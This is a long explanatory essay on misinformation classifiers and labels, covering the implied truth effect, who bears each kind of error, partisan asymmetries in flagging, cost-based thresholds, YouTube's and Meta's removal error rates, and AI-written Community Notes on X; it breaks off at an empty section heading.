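Seeing a claim repeatedly can make it seem more accurate, even to professional content moderators. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports experiments in which people rated 16 headlines, then judged the accuracy of 48, including the original 16. The effect was about as large among professional moderators and participants outside the West as in Western laboratories. Prompting moderators to think about accuracy when they first saw a headline reduced it. This matters for platforms that send doubtful posts to moderators, who may see the same rumour dozens of times in a week.

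Greater belief doesn't always change what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated their accuracy at 2.56 on average, compared with 2.18 among people who saw them once, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But their intention to get vaccinated didn't change. Most missed posts therefore probably do little harm to an average reader, and the harm is concentrated in cases like the hospital rumour, where someone acts on the claim at once.

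### How labels help the stories without them

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, identified another way a false story can benefit when a classifier misses it. If some false headlines carry warnings, readers may assume that a headline without one has passed a check.

This is a reasonable inference, as a simplified version of their model shows. Let p be the probability that a reader gives to a headline being true before looking for a label, and c the probability that fact-checkers have examined it. Assume that fact-checkers make no mistakes and label only what is false. By Bayes' rule,

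P(true | no label) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

A reader who gives a headline a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 80% on seeing no label if they think fact-checkers examine three-quarters of all headlines, but only to 51% if they think fact-checkers examine one in 20.

In 2017, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half the false headlines carried the warning that Facebook was then using, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average accuracy rating of 0.220 among participants who saw no warnings. Among those who saw warnings, the average was lower for the labelled false headlines, at 0.187, and higher for the unlabelled ones, at 0.229. The average for true headlines was also slightly higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. These differences are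 tiny, perhaps because many people didn't notice the warning or didn't understand it.

A second experiment, in 2019, used a more obvious label, "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

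These numbers allow a rough calculation of when labelling helps. Each label cuts willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 points, and each missing label raises it by 6.4. If both effects stayed the same whatever share of false headlines a platform labelled, sharing of false headlines would fall overall only when that share exceeded

6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4) = 32%.

In the experiment it was 75%, so labels did more good than harm. On Facebook it is surely much lower, since posts that fact-checkers had flagged made up only 0.3% of the views of vaccine links in early 2021.

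But the effects would not stay the same. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. By the formula above, people who believe that should become much more confident that an unlabelled headline is true, while people who know that a platform checks very little should not. For the labels to do more harm than good at Facebook's level of coverage, readers would have to greatly overestimate how much gets checked. Some readers do misread a missing label. In the 2017 experiment, 21.5% of participants asked about unlabelled headlines thought someone had checked and verified them.

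Other experiments with warning labels have not always found an implied truth effect. The participants here only said what they would share, but Pennycook and colleagues note that these answers correlate strongly with how often people share the same headlines on Twitter. I would treat the effect as real but dependent on what readers believe about coverage.

Their remedy was to stamp "TRUE" on headlines that had passed a check, so that a missing label would mean only that nobody had checked the headline. This eliminated and slightly reversed the implied truth effect, and willingness to share true headlines with the stamp rose from 40.9% to 46.0%. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a later study of fact-checks about the Olympics, cites the result as a solution to the problem. Labelling true headlines would take a lot of extra work, because fact-checkers seldom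 publish the verdict "true". If a program assigned the labels, some false negatives would also do more harm, because the program would sometimes stamp "TRUE" on a falsehood.

### Do corrections entrench false beliefs?

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that correcting people can strengthen the false belief. They think this is most likely in online communities that form around shared politics. They cite a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who gave people a correction of George W. Bush's false statements about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Strong conservatives who read the correction believed the false claim more than those who did not.

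That result has not held up well. Pennycook and colleagues cite three studies from 2018 and 2019 that did not find similar effects, and Nyhan himself led one of them. All three came out before the Bristol study.

In the experiments on implied truth, warnings also worked on false headlines that favoured the reader's own party, which is direct evidence against the idea that people dig in when a correction offends their politics. In the second experiment, warnings cut people's willingness to share these headlines from 33.7% to 16.7%, and other false headlines from 26.0% to 14.7%. The first experiment found the same pattern for belief, and no sign that warnings worked differently on Trump supporters.

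When DeVerna and colleagues randomly assigned people to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, they found no significant rise in belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Among participants who could choose whether to see the fact-checks, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe these headlines. That gap may not mean the fact-checks backfired, because people may be likelier to click on headlines they already half believe, or credulous people may open more fact-checks in general.

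So a platform has little reason to withhold a correct warning for fear that it will backfire, though smaller concerns remain. The effects of corrections often fade within days or weeks, as *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes, while the false claim may keep returning. People in these experiments also saw headlines on their own, without friends telling them that the fact-checkers were partisan. A community could come to distrust all of a platform's labels without believing any particular falsehood more strongly.

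That distrust depends partly on whether people think the platform is fair. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) surveyed 1,010 American social media users about ten ways of dealing with misinformation and found that support for each depended on how fair, effective and intrusive people thought it was. False positives are likely to make a classifier look less fair, less effective and more intrusive, particularly if they seem to fall mainly on one group.

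### Who pays for each kind of error

Neumann and colleagues analysed who can be wronged when a misinformation detector makes a mistake. Debates about moderation mostly concern the freedom of speech of a post's author, but Neumann and colleagues also consider the post's readers, the people it is about, and the people who supply evidence, such as users who report it. The table adapts their analysis.

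| Who is affected | Accurate post flagged | Misinformation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Loses reach and credibility | Gains an audience for a falsehood |
| Readers | Lose access to accurate information | Get worse information than other people do |
| People the post is about | An accurate account of them disappears | Suffer damage to their reputation, or worse |
| People with evidence | The platform ignores what they know about the claim | The platform ignores their reports |

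A post can do extreme harm to the people it is about, even if they don't use the platform and never read it. Neumann and colleagues mention WhatsApp rumours that convinced local people that certain individuals were a grave threat. A mob formed and murdered those individuals.

In this analysis, an injustice arises when such errors fall more heavily on one group. A builder can check for this by comparing false-positive rates between groups of authors, and false-negative rates between groups of readers or of people described. Because the two kinds of error harm different people, a classifier could treat authors equally and still protect one group of readers much less than another.

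Errors can also compound. Suppose the software that selects posts for checking picks up 80% of the misinformation aimed at a majority and 60% of that aimed at a minority. The classifier then recognises 90% and 70%, respectively, of the misinformation it receives. The platform therefore catches 72% of the misinformation aimed at the majority and 42% of that aimed at the minority, a gap of 30 percentage points, compared with 20 at each step.

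Neumann and colleagues didn't measure any of these gaps in a working misinformation classifier. Their closest evidence comes from hate speech detection, where researchers found that software disproportionately labelled tweets in African American English as toxic. It's reasonable to expect similar errors from a misinformation classifier that relies on writing style, but this needs testing.

There is better evidence that some parts of the world have fewer people checking claims. Neumann and colleagues calculated from the Duke Reporters' Lab's list that there were 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America, 133 in Europe, 90 in South America, 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. Organisations vary in size, so this is a crude measure of coverage. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the International Fact-Checking Network, an accreditation body, had 116 active signatories,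 about seven of them in Africa and nine in South America. The article gives Liberia's 2023 presidential election as an example of a vote for which a platform lacked partners who understood local conditions.

Fewer fact-checks mean fewer training labels and less evidence for a language model to find, so misinformation in these regions is more likely to go undetected. Shah's small model was also far worse at refuting false claims in Greek and Romanian than in English. Nearly all the experiments on labels described above tested Americans reading English, so it's unclear how much harm a wrong label does elsewhere.

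### Whose misinformation gets checked first

Even within one country and language, fact-checkers have to decide which posts to read first, and software increasingly suggests which. Neumann and Wolczynski simulated such a system to find out who benefits from it.

The simulation used three communities from a real network of Twitter users: a large one with about 75% of the people, a smaller minority community and a very small community of experts. The simulated users posted and shared true and false claims on two topics, one that mattered more to the majority and one that mattered more to the minority. For example, rules on collective bargaining might matter more to citizens, and rules on temporary work permits more to immigrants. A program learned from labelled examples which claims deserved checking, and claims that fact-checkers found false were removed from the network. The benefit to each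 community was the average reduction in false belief, weighted by how much the topic mattered to its members.

The researchers then varied one part of the design at a time.

| Design choice | Benefit to majority | Benefit to minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the most viral claims overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| Train on the most viral claims in each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
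| Labellers drawn at random | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| Equal numbers of labellers from each community | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| Labellers from the community that knows the topic best | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
| Fact-checkers take the top-ranked claims | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| Fact-checkers take the top-ranked claims on each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

The majority gained more under every design. Giving each community equal weight in the training data helped everyone, but it helped the majority most. Having the fact-checkers take the top claims from each topic did reduce the gap. It raised the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022, but lowered the benefit for the network as a whole from 0.030 to 0.025.

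Neumann and Wolczynski say that their numbers are useful for ranking designs but are not estimates for a real platform. The rows about labellers need particular caution because, according to the published formula, labellers who understand a topic well are less likely than misinformed ones to mark a falsehood as worth checking. That seems backwards, and it makes the large benefit from expert labellers hard to explain without looking at the code. The result about the fact-checkers' routine is easier to trust because it has a simple explanation. If most people care about one topic, a single ranked list will fill up with it.

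### When one side gets more of the penalties

In the United States, the loudest complaints about unequal errors come from conservatives. Reason reported that J. D. Vance, for example, blamed political bias for the difference in how platforms treat the two sides, but that a study in *Nature* cast doubt on this explanation.

MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises a study by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 election, half with #Trump2020 and half with #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

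The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. To decide which sites were low-quality, the researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate 60 news sites. Because critics might suspect the fact-checkers of bias, the researchers also asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people and got much the same answer. MIT Sloan reports in a later article that the pattern held even when only Republicans did the rating. Conservatism was also associated with sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

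A rule that penalises people for sharing low-quality news will penalise one side more if that side shares four times as much of it, even if whoever applies the rule doesn't know anyone's politics. The gap in suspensions therefore doesn't by itself show whether enforcement was biased, and the researchers say that their analysis doesn't rule out bias. They also caution that politically active Twitter users don't represent Americans in general. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so some of the suspensions may have had little to do with news links.

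Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, repeated the comparison using Community Notes instead of fact-checkers. They looked at notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Users proposed 218,382 notes, 60% of them on posts by Republicans. Contributors who usually disagree rated 19,569 of the notes helpful, and 70% of those were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. In a random sample of posts, more were by Democrats than by Republicans, so the difference was not simply due to Republicans posting more.

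The researchers had to infer each poster's party, mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 depending on the method. It is hard to blame this ratio on left-wing fact-checkers.

### The same error rate, with different results

Comparing how often a classifier is wrong about each side would be more informative than counting penalties, but there is more than one way to make the comparison. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts. Misinformation makes up 20% of group A's posts and 4% of group B's. In both groups, the classifier catches 80% of the misinformation and flags 5% of the accurate posts.

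| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 2,000 | 400 |
| Accurate posts | 8,000 | 9,600 |
| Misinformation flagged | 1,600 | 320 |
| Accurate posts flagged | 400 | 480 |
| All flags | 2,000 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 60% |

With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + rπ),

which rises as misinformation becomes rarer. Group A can complain that it gets two and a half times as many flags as group B. Group B can complain that most of its flags are mistakes. Both are right, although anyone who posts something accurate runs the same 5% risk in either group.

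The builder could try to bring the share of group B's flags that are wrong down to 20% as well. To do that while still catching 320 pieces of misinformation, the classifier would have to flag only 80 of group B's 9,600 accurate posts, a rate of 0.8%. An accurate post from group A would then be six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from group B. As long as misinformation is more prevalent in one group and the classifier catches the same share of it in both, the builder can't equalise both the false-positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong unless the classifier flags no accurate posts.

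### Is a neutral rule fair?

Rand argues that "even a completely politically neutral policy" against low-quality news will sanction conservatives more and may look biased without being so. On this reading, conservatives are penalised more because they share more low-quality news. A platform could equalise the penalties only by excusing falsehoods from one side or penalising harmless posts from the other, and either would be unfair to individuals. Several researchers made a similar argument to the Federal Trade Commission in replies that Tech Policy Press published. One reply adds that recommendation algorithms are more likely to reward right-leaning content, so conservatives may be gaining reach through recommendations while losing it through penalties.

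Critics can accept all the figures and still object. Penalising links to badly rated sites was a choice, and under that rule an accurate story on such a site counts against the person who shares it. A different rule that also makes no mention of politics, such as one against true but misleading headlines, might penalise different people. Public debate also suffers, whatever the cause, because a side that loses a fifth of its most active users in nine months has a weaker voice.

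A classifier can apply a neutral rule and still make more mistakes about one side. Verhoeven and colleagues' classifier, for example, flagged reliable publishers on the right far more often than reliable ones in the centre. If group A's false-positive rate in the example were 15% instead of 5%, it would receive 1,200 wrong flags instead of 400, and 43% of its flags would be mistakes. Its members would then have good grounds for complaint, even though they do post more misinformation. The Twitter suspensions and Community Notes totals can't show whether this happens, because nobody counted the accurate posts that were penalised.

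One side may receive more penalties because it shares more misinformation, so I don't think the number of penalties alone proves bias. A platform still needs to compare how often it wrongly flags each side's accurate posts, and a large gap between those false-positive rates would be unfair on almost any view.

Relaxing the rules for the side that complains is a poor remedy. Neumann and colleagues describe how Facebook reportedly changed its standards after conservatives accused it of bias, leaving unlabelled some content it would previously have flagged. The change benefited conservative publishers but left their readers, who are mostly conservatives too, with less protection from misinformation. Those readers already see more of it, according to *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022), which found that conservatives in Twitter discussions about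 COVID-19 were more likely both to share misinformation and to be exposed to it.

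## Setting the threshold and the action

Whether a classifier's flags are mostly right depends heavily on how common misinformation is. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate posts. The table shows its results on a million posts if 2% are misinformation and if 40% are. Those are about the lowest and highest shares that Bozarth, Saraf and Budak found in the same tweets using different lists of news sites. The last column shows the same classifier with a stricter threshold.

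| | 2% misinformation | 40% misinformation | 2% misinformation, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Correct flags | 18,000 | 360,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong flags | 49,000 | 30,000 | 980 |
| Misinformation missed | 2,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 27% | 92% | 91% |

At 2% prevalence, nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong, because legitimate posts outnumber misinformation by 49 to 1 and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. At 40% prevalence, only 8% of the flags are wrong, so a builder could get either result just by choosing a definition. In practice, a new definition would also relabel some posts, which would change the recall and the false-positive rate, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

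The stricter threshold cuts the wrong flags from 49,000 to 980, but the classifier then misses half of the misinformation. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a post is misinformation. Flagging the post costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and leaving it alone costs p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

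p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / 5, or 0.8. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a miss is nine times as bad, it is 0.1.

The same weights, 1 for a miss and 4 for a wrong flag, can be used to compare whole settings. At 2% prevalence, the weighted errors total 4 × 49,000 + 2,000 = 198,000 for the looser setting and 13,920 for the stricter one. With no classifier, all 20,000 pieces of misinformation get through and the total is 20,000, so the looser setting is about ten times worse than using no classifier.

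The rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. About 95% of MuMiN's claims are misinformation, so a model trained on them expects misinformation nearly everywhere. If it scores a post 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1, but the model started from odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, before it read a word. The post itself raised the odds by a factor of only 99 / 19, or 5.2. On a platform where 2% of posts are misinformation, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and

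(1 / 49) × 5.2 = 0.106,

which is a probability of 0.106 / 1.106, or about 0.10. To reach a corrected probability of 0.8, the post would need a raw score above 0.9997.

This correction works only if misinformation looks the same in the training data as on the platform, and legitimate posts do too, so that only the proportions differ. MuMiN doesn't meet that condition, because its true claims are ones that somebody doubted, whereas most legitimate posts on a platform are about things like dinner and football. The builder can check the corrected probabilities during the silent trial. About 80% of the posts given a probability of about 0.8 should turn out to be misinformation.

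There is no agreed unit for measuring the harm done by each kind of error. A wrong flag loses an author some readers, and a miss may send a stranger to the wrong hospital. Applying the rule requires only the ratio between the two harms, but choosing that ratio is still a moral judgement, and a sensible ratio for a rumour about a film star would be reckless for one about an emergency department. In *WiseDex*, a proposal for a misinformation-detection project, Resnick and Berinsky planned to survey the public, describing hypothetical systems that make different numbers of right and wrong decisions and asking people whether they would want each one turned on. That would measure what people tolerate, which may differ from how much the errors harm the people they affect.

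A rough ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a wrong flag is often enough to choose a threshold. In the example, the looser setting avoids 8,000 misses but adds 48,020 wrong flags, so it is better only if a miss is more than six times as bad as a wrong flag. People who disagree about whether a miss is half as bad or three times as bad can still agree on the stricter setting. Any threshold implies a ratio, even if the platform doesn't state one.

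### Choosing an action

A wrong flag does more harm if the platform deletes the post than if it sends the post to a moderator. Milder actions also prevent less harm when the flag is right. If C_FP is the harm done by a wrong flag and B is the harm the action prevents when the post is misinformation, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + B). The numbers in the table are invented, and the full harm of one missed post is set to 1.

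| Action | Cost if the post is legitimate | Harm prevented if it is misinformation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rank it lower | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Add a warning label | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Send it to a human reviewer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Of these actions, only human review suits the looser classifier at 2% prevalence, because 73% of its flags are wrong. The threshold for labelling is fairly high even though a wrong label does little damage, because a correct label also does little good.

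A threshold of 0.05 makes sense only if reviewers have time to read everything above it. Reading the 67,000 flags from a million posts, at a minute each, would take about 140 people an eight-hour day. Xiao and Mayer mention that popular platforms receive hundreds of thousands of posts a minute. At 200,000 a minute, reading every flag would take about 40,000 reviewers, and YouTube had roughly 10,000 in 2020.

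Review capacity therefore limits recall. Suppose the reviewers can read 10,000 of the million posts. Even if every post they read were misinformation, they would catch only half of the 20,000 pieces. If they read 10,000 of the stricter classifier's flags, they will find about 9,100, a recall of 46%. If they read 10,000 of the looser classifier's flags in no particular order, they will find about 2,700, or 13%. According to Resnick and Berinsky, a general misinformation model tuned for high recall would flag more posts than reviewers could handle, so platforms use settings that miss more misinformation. Resnick and Berinsky cite one sample in which Facebook failed to label 29% of the misinformation in English, 68% in Italian and 70% in Spanish.

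A platform can also limit action to posts that repeat a claim someone has already checked. The program then decides whether two posts make the same claim, which is easier than deciding whether a claim is true. But both the match and the old verdict can be wrong. If the match is right 95% of the time and the verdict 97% of the time, the chance that both are right is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. Given the figures in the table, 92% is high enough to rank a post lower but not to remove it.

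*WiseDex* builds on this approach. For each claim, its database would hold search terms in several languages and example posts that do and don't match. When a post came up for review, the software would suggest claims the post might contain, so the reviewer would only have to recognise the right one instead of remembering which rule applied. But matching doesn't help in a rumour's first few hours, before anyone has checked it.

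The action can also vary by topic. Twitter's COVID-19 rules once required removing posts that blamed the pandemic on a deliberate conspiracy, but only labeling posts that misrepresented how well vaccines protect people. A builder with rules like these has to work out the prevalence and set the threshold separately for each topic.

The last option is to rely on notes that users write. A program is then useful mainly for suggesting which posts need a note, and it can use a low threshold because a bad suggestion wastes only the volunteers' time.

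### YouTube's experiment with heavier automation

YouTube came close to testing a lower threshold in 2020, when the pandemic forced it to send many reviewers home. Normally its software passes suspect videos to human reviewers, who find each quarter that millions of them break no rules. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove fewer videos or let the software remove more without review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it chose the second option, knowing that it would take down some videos that broke no rules. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

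YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter (Tubefilter, 2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before (TheWrap, *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

These figures cover all of YouTube's rules, and it's hard to get an error rate from them. Only 1.4% of the removed videos were reinstated, but fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and some people with a good case probably didn't appeal. About half of the appeals succeeded, but we can't assume that half of all removals were wrong, since people who knew they had broken a rule had less reason to appeal. The true error rate was probably between these two figures, and higher than in the previous quarter.

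YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, which count against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. This reduced the harm done by a wrong flag, so it made sense alongside a lower threshold.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing reviewers back because machines couldn't be as precise as people. He named medical misinformation among the areas that need trained reviewers. He also defended the software. MyJoyOnline reported that more than half of the 11 million videos were removed before anyone had watched them. Speed is an advantage of automation, especially for rumours, but when a video is wrongly removed before anyone sees it, only its author will notice. Critics in the same article argued that software catches the obvious cases but lacks the cultural knowledge for the rest. In May 2020 YouTube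 had admitted that its systems were automatically deleting comments with certain phrases critical of the Chinese Communist Party, and blamed an error.

### Meta's count of its own mistakes

Meta cited mistaken removals as one reason for the changes it announced in January 2025, which included ending third-party fact-checking in the United States. In December 2024 it removed millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The estimate excluded actions against large-scale spam. Meta said its software would look mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and that it would rely more on user reports for lesser violations.

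The estimate is a good argument for raising the threshold for automated removal but a weak one for dropping fact-checkers, because a fact-checker's rating alone did not get a post deleted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, took a similar view. EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automation had caused all sorts of mistakes, but counted fact-checking among the tools that address false content without censoring it. FIRE, an American free-speech group, viewed the changes as a whole more favourably. It worried that users who think a platform censors their side will leave for smaller, more uniform platforms and become more extreme there. It was unsure whether Meta's plans would solve the problem but was glad that Meta had recognised it.

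Meta has since published regular figures on its mistakes:

| Period | Share of removals that were correct, Facebook | Share of removals that were correct, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (estimate for all of Meta's removals) | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| July to September 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| End of June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The 2025 row comes from Social Media Today and the 2026 row from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The direction is encouraging, though the first row may not be comparable with the others. Meta's figures come from people who label samples of its decisions, and Meta acknowledges that these labelers sometimes make mistakes. It may have two people review a sample and a third settle disagreements.

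A low error rate can still mean millions of mistaken removals. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but this came to more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes this count as a way of seeing how many people its errors affect. In the next quarter, Meta's error rate stayed about the same but the number of false positives more than doubled, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

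None of these figures is specific to misinformation, and none includes the violations Meta missed. Meta could raise precision by removing less, so the 91% figure would be more informative with an estimate of recall. Meta is also moving more enforcement to AI systems. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that these systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This improvement in both kinds of error may not carry over to misinformation, because solicitation is usually recognisable from the post and a false claim often isn't.

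### Community Notes and the programs that write them

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X relies on Community Notes for misleading posts, and that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. Before X shows a note, it needs about ten ratings and agreement between people who usually disagree, which is a very high threshold.

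Published notes are good, but many posts never get one. Miller and colleagues cite studies in which 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. However, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that about 10% of the notes people write for X are published. Contributors often disagree about whether a post needs a note. Zhang and colleagues examined posts with opposing notes and found that this was the most common kind of conflict, at 33%. They also cite research that found notes too slow to stop misinformation early, and open to manipulation by groups who coordinate their ratings.

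X has responded by letting AI programs write notes. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have been able to run these programs, while human contributors still decide which notes appear. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the following year. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed and 52% of those rated helpful, and its notes received 55% of the views of helpful notes.

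The program uses a series of thresholds. X sorts candidate posts into four feeds by how many users have requested a note, either directly or implicitly by asking Grok whether the post is true.

| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post on arrival | Share of posts with helpful human-written notes that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
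| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

The XXL feed has 57 times as many posts as the small one but only three times as many that ended up with a helpful human note. However, posts reach it about seven hours sooner. A model predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, to avoid wasting notes on the others, and passes only 17% of the XXL feed to the language models that write notes. This lowers the feed's coverage of posts with helpful human notes from 73% to 56%. Other models then reject weak drafts, more strictly on feeds where fewer users asked for a note.

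The main limit on the system is the raters' attention. More than half of the undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, so they couldn't have been published however good they were. The Community Writer therefore checks the ratings on its notes every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if a model is confident that it will fail. As a result, it used 22% of the ratings to produce 52% of the helpful notes. X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day, based on its record. The writer's score is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a score of 20% allows 500.

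When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the program's came first 60% of the time. It also reaches posts that people neglect, since 42% of posts with a helpful note have no human-written one. But 30% have only human-written notes, so volunteers are still needed. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found a similar advantage for AI, with 14.1% of AI-written notes rated helpful compared with 9.0% of human-written ones. Only 1.8% of notes that people and AI revised together were rated helpful. These notes also had far fewer raters, with a median of five, and about three-quarters of the posts they addressed had no other note.

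Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, so they are describing their own product. They have published the code for the Community Writer, which faces the same quotas and ratings as outside programs. They acknowledge that they didn't control for cost or for which feeds the other programs used. DiResta, who built one of the outside programs, observes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. A company that hosts the posts, owns the main program that writes the notes and supplies its language model has a lot of influence over which corrections exist, even if it doesn't choose which ones appear.

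I think the bigger worry is that the model that selects posts is trained on whether a post received a note rated helpful, not on whether the post was misleading. A false claim that splits people along party lines may never get such a note, however many good ones people write, because the raters won't agree. The model therefore learns to skip posts like that. The program can get steadily better at finding posts that people will agree about while missing the contested falsehoods that divide them most.

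Evidence from the midterms gives this concern some support. A study reported in eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) found that X's notes failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the elections, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted. That was in October, a year after AI writers arrived. They had increased the supply of notes, but the requirement for agreement had not changed.

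In July 2026 Musk said that X would also send a direct message to users who had seen a post before it received a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). This would make a slow note more useful, though it couldn't undo a vote already cast or a drive already made to the wrong hospital.

### Replacing fact-checkers with notes

Meta measures its American notes programme by volume. By September 2026, the programme had 1.4 million contributors, who had produced more than 50,000 notes. In July, more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note. Meta also said that notes appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks used to. Mündges replies that 50,000 notes is 0.036 per contributor, and that contributors who never see their notes published may lose interest.

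*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) provides the best evidence on coverage. Among posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

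Meta is counting notes and Mantzarlis is counting how many professionally debunked posts have one, so both can be right. The posts AFP chose to check aren't a random sample of misinformation, and Meta's users may be adding useful context to thousands of posts that no agency would have checked. But 3% is very low for a replacement for fact-checking. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted".

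Meta now wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. It is testing them in 16 Latin American countries, where the public cannot yet see them (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). The test can therefore measure whether contributors there write notes and agree on them, but not how the notes affect readers. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, has asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with notes. So has the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board warned that notes alone are not a sufficient substitute and that dropping fact-checkers could cause harm offline (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

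The board's position fits the evidence better than Meta's. Notes and fact-checks cover different posts, so a country that has both will have more misinformation corrected than a country with only one. On Meta's platforms, a "False" rating also reduces a post's reach, which a note does not. If Meta ends fact-checking in Latin America, a false rumour there could have a note that everyone agrees with and still be shown to just as many people.

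## Documenting, auditing and revising the classifier

Most of a classifier's decisions are not public, so outsiders who want to check one depend on what its builders wrote down. Community Notes, by contrast, are public, so anyone can count how many debunked posts on Instagram carry one. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recommend disclosing choices and interests, continuing to re-evaluate in context, and reporting uncertainty. They call this agenda tentative and offer no evidence that it leads to better classifiers. A platform could also publish every caveat they ask for and still run the same program.

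### Disclosure, evaluation and uncertainty

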